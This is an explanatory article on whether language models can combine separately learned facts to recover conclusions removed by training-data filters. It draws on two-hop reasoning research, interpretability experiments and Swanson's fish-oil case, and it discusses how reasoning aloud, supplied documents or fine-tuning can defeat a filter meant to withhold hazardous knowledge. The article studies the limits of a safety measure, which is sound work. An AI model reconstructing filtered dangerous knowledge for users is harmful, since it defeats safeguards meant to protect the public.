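# Can language models deduce facts that were filtered from their training data?

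## Facts, hops and what a filter removes

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. It may learn things from them that its developers would rather it did not know. Biological weapons are the usual worry. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices real help in developing such weapons. Many safeguards are applied to a finished model, for instance by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. With training-data filtering, the developer instead deletes the dangerous text before training starts, so that the model never learns from it.

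The narrowest kind of filter, an explicit-statement filter, removes only the documents or passages that state the unwanted conclusion. But the conclusion can also follow from other facts that look harmless individually, which the filter therefore leaves in place. A model trained only on the remaining text might be able to deduce the conclusion from those facts.

An invented case makes the question concrete.

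- Fact 1: The Harrow archive is in the only building Ida Venn designed.
- Fact 2: Ida Venn designed the Telby Corn Exchange.
- Conclusion: The Harrow archive is in the Telby Corn Exchange.

Suppose a developer wants to keep the archive's location from a model and deletes every page that places the archive in the Corn Exchange. A local-history newsletter still mentions in passing that the archive is in the only building Venn designed, and a biographical dictionary still lists the Corn Exchange under Venn's name. Together, these texts reveal the location, though neither does alone. If Venn had designed five buildings, they would leave five candidates. A topic filter goes further and removes text about a whole subject, whether or not it states the conclusion. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes such a filter for text related to biological threats.

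### Atomic facts, hops and layers

Fact 1 and Fact 2 are atomic facts, single statements that each link two things by one relation. A hop is a step from one thing to another through such a fact. One hop leads from the Harrow archive to Ida Venn, and another from Ida Venn to the Telby Corn Exchange. Venn is the bridge entity, the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second. Researchers often write the hops as nested functions. If *f* takes an archive to the architect whose only building holds it, and *g* takes an architect to their only building, then *g*(*f*(Harrow archive)) = Telby Corn Exchange. A question that needs both functions is a two-hop question.

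A model acquires most of its facts in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next word (strictly the next token, which may be a piece of a word) across the whole collection. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of texts, usually to change how the model behaves or to add particular knowledge. Both stages adjust the network's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that nobody can find and delete a single piece of information in those parameters as one would delete a database record. This is a large part of the appeal of filtering, because before training the facts are still in documents, which are easy to delete.

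To produce a token, the network sends its input through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before it. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass, and it runs in one direction only. As Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) explain in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, a model can therefore look up and combine two facts in a single pass only if the layers that store the first fact come before the layers that store the second. Suppose the network stores the link from the archive to Venn around layer 20, and the link from Venn to the Corn Exchange around layer 10. By the time the model has retrieved Venn's name, the computation has already passed the layer where it could have used the name to find the Corn Exchange.

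Chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, avoids this problem. Once the model has written that the archive is in Ida Venn's only building, those words become part of the input to the next pass, so the bridge entity is available from the first layer. A model that answers immediately has to combine the stored facts inside the network, which is called latent composition.

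### From the compositionality gap to latent composability

A model that fails a two-hop question may not know one of the facts, so a test of composition must also check each fact separately. Press and colleagues did this in 2022 with OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic topics. The models often failed a question even when they could answer each of its hops, a shortfall the researchers called the compositionality gap. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found the gap again in newer models and on a wider range of tasks. When a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, got every hop right, it still got the combination wrong 20% to 100% of the time, depending on the task.

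Latent composability measures successes instead. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, define it as the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly and directly, among those for which it knows both single facts. They exclude questions that the model can also get right when the person or thing the question is about is removed from the wording, since the model may be guessing. They also exclude correct answers in which the model wrote out an intermediate step or listed several candidates.

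Here is the calculation with invented numbers. Someone puts 1,000 questions like the one about the archive to a model. It answers both single-hop questions correctly in 600 cases, and the other 400 drop out because they tell us nothing about composition. Of the 600 two-hop questions it gets 160 right. In 85 of those, however, it gives the same right answer when the archive's name is missing from the question, and in another 15 it wrote down a step on the way. These 100 drop out too, which leaves 60 right answers among 500 questions:

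latent composability = 60 / 500 = 12%

With the doubtful cases left in, the figure would have been 160 / 600, or about 27%.

Composition is hard to measure largely because models can reach the right answer through shortcuts that don't require it. If "Harrow archive" and "Telby Corn Exchange" appeared in the same training document, a model may link them directly, without going through Ida Venn. Yang and colleagues checked the celebrity questions of Press and colleagues against one public training corpus and found that the first and last entities occurred together at least once for about 85% of the questions. For their own test, they kept only questions whose first and last entities never appear in the same document in a collection of about 4.8 billion documents.

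That condition resembles what a thorough explicit-statement filter leaves behind. It is in fact stricter, because the filter removes statements that link the archive to the Corn Exchange but may leave in a tourist leaflet that happens to list both. Scores on such a test are therefore much more relevant to filtering than scores on questions that allow shortcuts. The match is still imperfect, because Yang and colleagues' questions state how the facts connect, such as by asking about the Olympics held in the year a certain actor was born, whereas someone looking for the archive will just ask where it is. The plain question may well be harder, since it doesn't hint that an architect is the link.

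### When a filter is sufficient

Bogen and colleagues warn that training a new model without certain data guarantees that those data did not shape its parameters, but guarantees nothing about what the model will produce. For example, a developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman, and the model might still produce pictures that resemble him, because models generalise beyond the exact content of their training data. They distinguish information that a developer can observe in the training data, and so delete, from information latent in patterns across many documents, which removal does not act on directly.

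One has to judge a filter by the outputs of a model trained only on the text it keeps. The filter is *sufficient* for a given conclusion if, under a stated kind of access to the model, the model produces that conclusion at or below a chosen rate.

The choice of rate should account for guessing and repeated attempts. If Telby has only four buildings large enough for an archive, a model that has learned only that the archive is in Telby will be right a quarter of the time by guessing, and no filter on statements about the archive's building can push the rate much below that. A comparison model, trained without Fact 1 as well, would give an estimate of the guessing rate. If a model names the Corn Exchange in 2% of independent attempts, someone who asks a hundred times has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing the right answer at least once. How much this helps depends on whether they can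 tell the right answer from the wrong ones, which they can do for a building by going to look.

The kind of access usually makes a larger difference. There are four to consider:

- Answering at once. The prompt contains only the question, and the model writes no reasoning before its answer.
- Reasoning aloud. The model may write a chain of thought first.
- Answering with documents. The prompt contains relevant text, or the model can search for it. A user who supplies the dictionary entry on Venn needs the model to know only Fact 1, and a user who supplies the newsletter too needs it to know neither.
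- Answering after fine-tuning. Someone who has the model's parameters, or access to a developer's fine-tuning service, trains it further, possibly on the very text that the filter removed.

Whether a filter is sufficient can depend on whether the model may reason before it answers. Yang and colleagues measured a composability of 7.6% for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, when it had to answer immediately, and 92.8% when it could reason aloud. If those figures held for conclusions that a filter had removed, and the developer had set the limit at 10%, the filter would be sufficient against a user who gets only immediate answers but would do almost nothing against one who lets the model reason aloud.

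### The argument against explicit-statement filters

The case against relying on explicit-statement filters rests on four premises.

1. Retention: after the filter has removed every statement of the conclusion, the facts that imply it are still in the training data.
2. Learning: the model learns those facts well enough to recall each of them.
3. Combination: the model can combine them, either in a single pass or in written steps.
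4. Elicitation: someone with a given kind of access can get the model to produce the result.

If all four premises hold for the same set of facts, the filter is not sufficient under that kind of access. The argument is valid, so anyone defending the filter has to deny a premise, and each can be false in particular cases.

Retention depends partly on whether the filter removes whole documents or single passages. If the newsletter article that contains Fact 1 also names the Corn Exchange as the archive's home, a document-level filter removes Fact 1 along with the conclusion, while a passage-level filter may leave Fact 1 in. It is doubtful that a model would learn a fact that appears once in billions of documents. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the results of earlier experiments on combining facts as mixed, because models can draw deductions from propositions in their training data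 but struggle to chain several together. Elicitation can fail for simple reasons, such as the model refusing to answer or the user never thinking to ask.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose the filter in the invented test above kept all the supporting facts. The model knew both facts for 60% of the questions, and in 12% of those cases it combined them without reasoning aloud, so direct questions would recover about 0.60 × 0.12 = 7.2% of the removed conclusions. If reasoning aloud raised the 12% to 90%, the model would recover 54%. Better reasoning alone could not raise the share above 60%, because the model did not learn both facts for the remaining questions, though a user could supply the missing facts in the prompt.

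### Deduction from a few facts, induction from many hints

The archive example is a deduction because the conclusion must be true if both facts are true. A model that draws such a conclusion from its training data without writing out the steps is doing out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, uses the term whenever a model reaches a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning and that reasoning does not appear in the context window, the text the model is processing. In Evans's two-hop example, someone asks who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and the model immediately names the winner.

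A model might also infer a filtered fact by induction. Suppose no surviving text connects the archive with an architect, but several hundred visitors' letters mention the walk from the station, the smell of grain in the stairwell, or the market under the reading-room windows. Together, the letters might be enough to work out where the archive is, even though no single letter is. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes the same problem with dangerous knowledge, where a developer redacts every explicit mention of a hazardous fact but implicit evidence for it remains in, say, descriptions of standard laboratory protocols.

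A filter can block the deduction by removing either Fact 1 or Fact 2, unless another pair of facts leads to the same building. But removing one letter, or even twenty, hardly weakens the inductive case.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

Published texts can together support a conclusion that none of them states. Don Swanson, of the University of Chicago's library school, called this "undiscovered public knowledge" in 1986. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, describe its basic form. One set of articles establishes that A influences B, and another that B influences C. Neither set cites the other, and no third article cites the two together. Anyone who read both sets could infer that A might influence C, but scientists specialise, and quite possibly nobody has.

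Swanson's first case connected dietary fish oil with Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers spasm. *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles on the blood changes that fish oil causes with 34 articles on how similar changes might help Raynaud patients. One link was blood viscosity. A fatty acid in fish oil can lower it, and researchers had reported that it was abnormally high in people with Raynaud's. The two groups of articles contained virtually no references to each other, and nobody had published the hypothesis that fish oil might help. An explicit-statement filter set to delete every article that proposed this hypothesis would have deleted nothing, and Swanson could still have reached it.

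A controlled trial with 32 patients at Albany Medical College later gave the hypothesis some clinical support. Swanson cited it as such in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), and *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports the details. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time before cold brought on an attack had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. The benefit appeared in patients with the primary form of the condition but not in those with the secondary form, which accompanies another disease.

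That restriction points to a difference from the Harrow archive, since "influences" does not chain as reliably as "is in the only building designed by". Even if fish oil thins the blood and thinner blood helps Raynaud patients, fish oil may do nothing for a particular patient because the effect is too small or something else cancels it. Swanson and Smalheiser therefore offered the link between two literatures as an association worth investigating, not as proof. Dangerous scientific knowledge is probably more like the fish oil case than the archive, so a model that pieces it together may end up with a good hypothesis but no certainty.

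Real cases also don't always divide neatly into deduction and induction. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) lists several forms that undiscovered public knowledge can take. They include the undrawn conclusion from two or more premises, as in the archive example, and the cumulative evidence of weak, independent tests, which is closer to the visitors' letters. Swanson's second case, a link between magnesium deficiency and migraine, had something of both because it ran through eleven separate intermediate connections. Removing one of the eleven would have left most of the argument intact.

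Finding such links was slow. Swanson reached the fish-oil hypothesis by trial and error, and Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, in an essay for the OECD, call the number of possible A-to-C links in the literature astronomical. Even 10,000 statements form about 50 million pairs, nearly all worthless. But Swanson could search the databases, put the articles side by side and take notes, much like a model that reasons aloud with documents in its prompt. A model that answers without reasoning aloud first must recall the bridge entity and use it within the same forward pass.

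## How a model combines two known facts in one pass

A model that completes the sentence "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" with "Yoko Ono" may have first identified John Lennon, the bridge entity, without writing his name. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues used sentences like this one in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) to work out where in the network each hop takes place.

The network keeps a hidden state, a list of typically several thousand numbers, for every input token, and each layer updates all of these states. A layer has two main parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention copies information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the state at "*Imagine*" can draw on "the spouse of the performer of", which comes before it, but not on "is", which comes after. The MLP works on one token at a time and seems to hold much of the factual knowledge.

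Biran and colleagues describe three stages. In the early layers, the state at "*Imagine*" comes to represent John Lennon. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token, "is", where the model makes its prediction. In the later layers, the state at "is" comes to represent Yoko Ono. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough (2026)* describes a similar handover partway through the layers of a model trained from scratch.

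If the representation of Lennon reaches the last token only after the layers that can retrieve his spouse, the model will fail the two-hop question, even though it correctly completes "The spouse of John Lennon is".

### Evidence for each hop

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues made an early attempt to detect both hops, using 45,595 prompts and three sizes of Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. Several of the same researchers published the shortcut-free test of latent composability some months later.

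Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested whether a model had identified the bridge by converting its intermediate layers into probabilities for words. A model normally converts only the final layer's state this way, to predict the next token. Applying the conversion to an earlier layer is called the *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The team compared "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with the same sentence about "Thriller", and measured the probability of "Stevie" at the end of the song title. If the model works out who the singer is, that probability should be higher for "Superstition". At the best layer, the bridge was more probable in the matching prompt in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, where chance would give 50%.

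The second hop needed an intervention. The researchers nudged the hidden state in the direction that most increased the reading of Stevie Wonder, then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If **x** is the hidden state, *R*(**x**) the strength of the reading and *C*(**x**) the similarity of the two sets of predictions, the test asks whether

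d/dα *C*(**x** + α∇*R*(**x**)) > 0 at α = 0.

The second-hop test was positive in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases for the three models, from smallest to largest, so the second hop did not improve with size as the first had. Both tests succeeded in the same case about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

This is fairly weak evidence. The second test records only the direction of a tiny change, so a case counts as a success even if the bridge barely affects the answer. But success rates also varied widely across question types. With the largest model, 12 of the 52 types had more than 64% of cases pass both tests, where 64% is the rate expected if each hop succeeded independently 80% of the time.

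### Bridges that arrive too late

Biran and colleagues started with 82,020 two-hop queries and six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They dropped any query that a model could answer with the song or the relation missing, as in "The spouse of *Imagine* is". For each model, they compared queries it answered correctly with queries it got wrong even though it answered correctly when prompted for each fact separately.

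Researchers read the hidden states with a method called Patchscopes, which copies a state from the query into a second prompt. That prompt gives examples such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East" and ends with a placeholder. When the copied state replaces the placeholder's state, the model tends to write a short description of whatever the copied state represents. This can reveal an entity in early layers where the logit lens shows nothing recognisable.

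The bridge was readable at the end of the description in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and whether it then answered correctly. In the 32-layer, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the bridge first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it didn't. In the correct cases, the answer became readable at the last token at layer 13.5 on average. In four of the six models, the bridge became readable later when the model failed, though in one of them by only 0.2 layers. In the other two, it became readable slightly earlier when the model failed, so a late bridge can't be the whole explanation for the failures.

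Reading a state shows what information it contains but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers use patching, in which they replace one internal state with another and check whether the output changes. *PatchLens (2026)* gives an example in which a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one token substitutes the state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that state was enough to change the answer.

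Biran and colleagues' variant, back-patching, copies a state from a later layer into an earlier layer of the same query, so that it goes through the layers in between again. For 32% to 66% of the queries that a model had got wrong, at least one such move produced the right answer, which suggests that the missing fact was often in layers the computation had already passed. However, a 32-layer network has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and one success among them was enough to count, so some of the corrections may be due to luck.

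A more direct test of timing came in November 2026 from Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*. Shi took two-hop questions, such as one about the head of state of a person's country of citizenship, and replaced the state at the end of the description with the state the same model produces when it reads the country's name in a neutral sentence. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers, this worked in layers 2 to 10, and in the newer Qwen3-8B in layers 6 to 12. Accuracy on the second hop rose from 3–6% to 20–26%, not far below the 22–34% that the models reached when the question simply named the country. In late layers the same replacement failed. Since Shi chose the layer in advance of the outcome and supplied the correct bridge, this is better evidence than back-patching that a bridge can come too late. (Shi's main purpose was to explain why models can recite newly taught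 facts but often fail to combine them with others.)

Models may be able to retrieve facts through later layers as well as early ones. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, traced how two 8-billion-parameter models retrieve single facts, such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue. On average, the models had finished the necessary processing of the name by about layer 5 in Llama 3.1 and layer 8 in Qwen3. But for roughly 80% of the facts, the researchers found another set of layers that could also do this processing, ending on average at layers 14 and 18 respectively. If a model can use these later layers, it might still retrieve a fact about the bridge even when it identifies the bridge late. Hochman and colleagues could not tell whether models use these layers in normal operation or whether the alternative routes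 are just left over from training.

Models that read images can have a similar problem. *Too Late to Recall (2025)* compares three LLaVA models, which answer questions about pictures, with the text models they were built on. The text models retrieve facts in early layers at the entity's name. When the LLaVA models are shown a picture of the entity instead, they fail to use those layers. This failure isn't inevitable, since two other image-reading models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, use much the same early layers for a picture as for a name.

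### A circuit and a shortcut side by side

A model can work out the bridge and also have a more direct route to the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found both in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completed their prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

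The researchers first built a replacement model, an approximate copy of Haiku in which 30 million *features* stand in for the MLPs' neurons. A feature often corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as Texas, whereas a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer. The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". These features form a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a computation, and this circuit performs both hops. A shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin operated alongside it.

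Because the replacement model is only approximate, the researchers checked the circuit in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and Haiku then named other state capitals. In the most telling test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain on its own.

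Lindsey and colleagues present this as a success, and say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Later work makes the case look less exceptional. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) put 100 similar questions about capitals to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model, and their automated method found features for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Suppressing those features lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their strength raised it. This also held for questions the model had initially got wrong, so it may have failed partly because it represented the intermediate place too weakly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces the same kind of question to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

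The effect extends beyond capitals. In *CaKE (2025)*, researchers working with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters replaced the bridge entity's representation at the last token with another entity's. The answer changed to match the new entity in more than 80% of cases.

Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents, so Haiku unsurprisingly has a shortcut between them. Filtering out all those documents should remove most of the shortcut, but the circuit might still form. The best evidence that it can comes from OLMo 7B, whose training data is public. Yang and colleagues tested it at points during pretraining on questions whose first and last entities never appeared in the same training sequence. Of 110 questions for which it learned both facts and probably wasn't guessing, it got 13 right at some point, and in 12 of those it had learned the two single facts first. So the model did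 combine facts without having seen the first and last entities together, but only rarely.

Whether the circuit forms seems to depend a good deal on the type of bridge. Yang and colleagues also applied Patchscopes to Mistral 7B, another open model, and found the bridge in its hidden states more often when it was a country than when it was a year. Models were also much better at combining facts when the bridge was a country.

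### Do the hops follow the order of the layers?

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) disputes the account so far, in which the model resolves the bridge in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. The paper used Patchscopes to study GPT-J (an open model from 2021) and Llama 3 8B on questions with two, three and four hops, keeping only those where the model answered both the full question and all its single facts correctly. On four-hop questions, Llama 3's final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge became readable at the end of the subject's name, at layer 5.6. This should not happen if the model had to work through the hops in order.

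They propose instead that the model recalls many entities and then selects one. The MLPs in the early layers bring up entities that the words so far make likely, including some that belong to later hops. This happens at several tokens at once, so the answer may surface at the end of the question before any bridge is readable. Attention in the deeper layers then extracts the entity that fits the question. In their view, an early trace of the answer works a bit like intuition, because it biases the choice without resulting from a worked-out chain. They would also explain back-patching differently. Putting a late state into an early layer strengthens a recall that was too weak the first time, and need not let a delayed hop retrieve its fact.

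For two-hop questions, the conflict with the earlier account is smaller than it sounds. Llama 3's bridge became readable at layer 4.6 on average and its answer at layer 10.1, and Liu and colleagues write that they observe no inversion there. But among the 258 individual two-hop questions for which both entities were readable, the answer came strictly first in 37%, and that share rose to 70% for four-hop questions. GPT-J's four-hop averages still follow the expected order, with the first bridge at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5.

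It is also unclear how much we can infer from the first readable layer. Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes produces noisy text from early layers, and that the names of common countries or cities can appear by coincidence. When they filtered out 90% of the outputs in two different ways, Llama 3's four-hop inversion remained but shrank to between 0.2 and 0.8 layers. Hochman and colleagues found that Patchscopes could recover an entity's name along only about 9% to 13% of the main routes by which their models retrieved facts. A model can evidently use an entity that Patchscopes fails to read, so it may have used a bridge much earlier than the layer where the bridge becomes readable. This also makes the layer averages in Biran and colleagues' study less reliable.

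Patching is therefore a better way to settle the dispute. Ideally, the test questions would use first and last entities that never occurred together in training, since an early answer could otherwise come from a shortcut. An experimenter could replace the bridge with another entity at each layer in turn, and separately erase any early trace of the answer at the last token. If the hops run in order, replacing the bridge should change the answer, and erasing the early trace should make little difference. If Liu and colleagues are right, erasing the trace should often change the answer even when the bridge is intact.

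Researchers have done something close to the second half of this, but without the restriction on co-occurrence. They corrupted one state at a time and measured the drop in the right answer's probability. Corrupting early states at the last few tokens did more damage than corrupting those at the subject in GPT-J, but much less in Llama 3 8B, the stronger model. These results, the swaps from Texas to California, and the failure of late injections make it likely that capable models rely on the bridge for many two-hop questions. The evidence that each hop has its own block of layers is much weaker.

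### What has to happen inside the Harrow example

Suppose someone asks the filtered model to complete "The only building by the architect whose sole work houses the Harrow archive is the". At the word "archive", the model has to retrieve Ida Venn, whose link to the archive may have appeared in only one newsletter in its training data. It has to do this in an early enough layer, and in a form that later layers can use to look up her buildings. Attention must then carry that representation to the last token, where one of the remaining layers has to retrieve the Telby Corn Exchange.

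The model also has to rank the Corn Exchange above other candidates. For Dallas and Austin, the shortcut and the circuit favour the same answer. Here the filter has removed the texts that would have created a helpful shortcut, but more general associations remain. These may favour another answer, such as the town library, because libraries often hold archives, and they might outweigh a weak signal from the circuit.

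If someone asks only where the archive is, the model would have to recall Venn just because it associates Venn with the archive. The broad early recall that Liu and colleagues describe could do this, but nothing in the question particularly prompts the model to go on to recall facts about Venn.

If the model does answer "the Telby Corn Exchange", its developer could use patching to help determine whether it combined the two facts or the filter missed a document. The developer would replace the representation of Venn with that of another architect who designed only one building, in the layers where such swaps are known to work. If the model then names the other architect's building, it was combining the two facts. If it still names the Corn Exchange, it probably has a direct association from text that survived the filter, such as the tourist leaflet.

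## Composing facts learned in separate documents

When a two-hop question is about real people and places, researchers can rarely be sure that no training document stated the answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans avoided this problem by inventing the facts, so no earlier document could have stated the answer and a model had to combine the facts or guess. They also chose which facts appeared together in a document, which makes their experiment a fairly direct test of whether a model can connect premises that a filter has left in separate documents.

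### Two invented facts

The main experiment used 693 invented triplets, each made up of two people and a city. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay comes from a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born, and Hay is the bridge entity.

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned models on both facts from every triplet, always in separate documents. They worded each item in 30 ways so that the models would learn the fact and not just one wording of it. For 450 triplets, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, with and without a chain of thought, to give the models practice in combining facts. For the other 243, the training data included only the two separate facts, and the test questions came from these triplets.

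The four models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They recalled the individual facts well and did well on the test questions when they could write out their reasoning first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The researchers also restricted the two open models' output to answers that occurred in the test, but this didn't help.

Training might make the right city more likely, but not by enough to change the model's answer. To check, the researchers measured the loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to a text. They compared the loss on the right answers with the loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. The loss was no lower on the right answers. It should have been lower if learning about Russ and Hay had made Showing even slightly more likely as the answer for Russ. Changing the mix of training examples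 made no difference to immediate answers, although leaving out the worked chains of thought made the models much worse at reasoning aloud.

In 2024 the paper was titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, with a subtitle stating that models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. The name echoes the "reversal curse", an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". The November 2025 version has a more cautious title, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, and reports conditions under which the same kind of model succeeds. Other researchers still call the failure the two-hop curse.

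### Forcing the order and supervising the bridge

Balesni and colleagues tested whether the models had failed because they stored the two hops in the wrong order. They made Llama 3 8B store the first-hop facts in earlier layers than the second-hop facts, but its immediate answers did not improve.

They also tried to make the model work out the bridge before answering, by adding a term to the training loss that penalised the model when its intermediate state did not represent Hay. They tried two versions of this term, and neither helped. One used the logit lens and rewarded an intermediate state that decoded to "Hay". The other rewarded similarity between the intermediate state and the embedding of "Hay", the list of numbers that the network uses for that token when it appears in the input.

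This second failure is less informative than it looks. The extra penalty fell to zero on the training questions but stayed near chance level on the test questions, so the model had apparently memorised the bridge for each training question without learning to work out bridges in general. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model that did identify Hay in time would have gone on to find Showing. The researchers also acknowledge that the extra term never rewarded the model for using the bridge to look anything up.

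### Facts in the same document or the same prompt

Llama 3 8B did much better when both facts about a triplet always appeared in the same training document, with the marriage stated first. In that setup, it answered some test questions immediately. It also answered some without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts, mixed in random order with the facts about ten other triplets.

These successes probably have different causes. When both facts are in the prompt, the model can attend to them directly and doesn't need to retrieve either from its parameters. In the shared training document, "Showing" comes shortly after "Russ", so a model trained to predict the next token can learn that association as a shortcut, even though no sentence in the document gives the birthplace of Russ's spouse.

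Separating the two facts with a few sentences about the couple's heights and climbing trips hardly affected accuracy. Separating them with facts about three other triplets lowered it, and with ten other triplets accuracy fell to chance. Even then, the model had learned something, because its loss was lower on the right answers than on random ones.

A filter that removes only explicit statements could easily miss a document that implies a fact without stating it. For example, a history of Telby might mention that the Harrow archive is in Ida Venn's only building, and two paragraphs later describe the Corn Exchange as Venn's work. The filter would keep this document, and a model could learn from it to associate the archive with the Corn Exchange. A filter that assessed what each document implies as a whole would have a good chance of catching it, because both facts are in the same document.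 It would not have that chance with the newsletter and the biographical dictionary, because each contains only one of the facts.

### One invented fact and one natural fact

Balesni and colleagues also tested whether a model can combine a new fact with one it already knows. They made 17 sets of about 20 facts, each linking fictional people to real things. In one set, for example, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on one set at a time, then asked questions that also required facts it should have learned in pretraining, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. Since Nadia is fictional, no document could have linked her with Scala's creator, Martin Odersky.

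The model recalled more than 99% of the new first-hop facts and about 65% of the natural second-hop facts. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions immediately. These figures allow a rough estimate of latent composability. If knowing one fact is independent of knowing the other, the model knew both for about 0.99 × 0.65 = 64% of the questions, so

latent composability ≈ 0.20 / 0.64 ≈ 31%

The independence assumption hardly matters. Because the model knew almost every first fact, the share of questions for which it knew both must be between 64% and 65% however the two are related. A bigger problem is that the estimate counts every right answer as a successful combination, though some must be lucky guesses. Shi later ran a slightly larger version of the test, with 18 sets and 1,380 questions, and found that Llama 3 8B got 8% right before it learned the fictional facts. If 8% of the original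 questions were also guessable, and the model knew both facts for all of them, excluding them gives (0.20 − 0.08) / (0.64 − 0.08), or about 21%.

The size of the effect also depends on the model. In Shi's version, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama 3 8B from 8% to 17%, but Qwen2.5-7B only from 9% to 11%. Balesni and colleagues' result therefore shows that a model can combine two separately learned facts without writing out its reasoning, which their first experiment had given reason to doubt, but not that models do this reliably.

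The new fact can also be the second hop. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned OLMo 7B on new facts that served as either the first or the second hop. After learning that John Doe lives in Tokyo, the model was asked which language people speak in Doe's city. After learning that Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, it was asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. The researchers ranked the right answer against the answers to the other questions, with 0 as the best rank. The average rank was a little over 9 for both kinds of question before fine-tuning. Afterward, it was 0.0 when the new fact was the first hop and 1.8 when it was the second.

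Ranking is an easier test than producing the answer, and the effect appeared only at certain learning rates (how much each training step changes the parameters). Feng and colleagues also froze the first 24 of the model's 32 layers during fine-tuning. The model still learned the new facts perfectly but could no longer use them well as first hops. When they instead froze the last eight layers, it could no longer use them well as second hops. Ordinary fine-tuning evidently writes a fact into both early and late layers, and a model needs the early copy to use the fact as a first hop and the late copy to use it as a second hop.

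Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*. They measured how many two-hop questions and answers models of different sizes could learn. The results fit the hypothesis that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer immediately, but only once if it can write out its reasoning first. They looked for the two copies with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal states, but found no sign of them.

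If fine-tuning already spreads facts across the layers, it is less surprising that forcing the storage order didn't help in Russ and Hay's experiments, but the complete failure on wholly invented facts is harder to explain. Fine-tuned facts can be combined with others, so that failure isn't simply due to fine-tuning storing facts differently from pretraining.

### A name to produce and an entity to look up

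Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem arises because the model learns the bridge entity as an output in one document and as an input in the other. When the model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, training adjusts its internal state so that it produces the token "Hay". When it separately learns that Hay comes from the city of Showing, "Hay" is part of the input, and the model learns to retrieve the city from the state that this input creates. Training doesn't require the two states to be alike. On the two-hop question, the model may therefore reach a state that can produce the word "Hay" but can't be used to retrieve Hay's birthplace.

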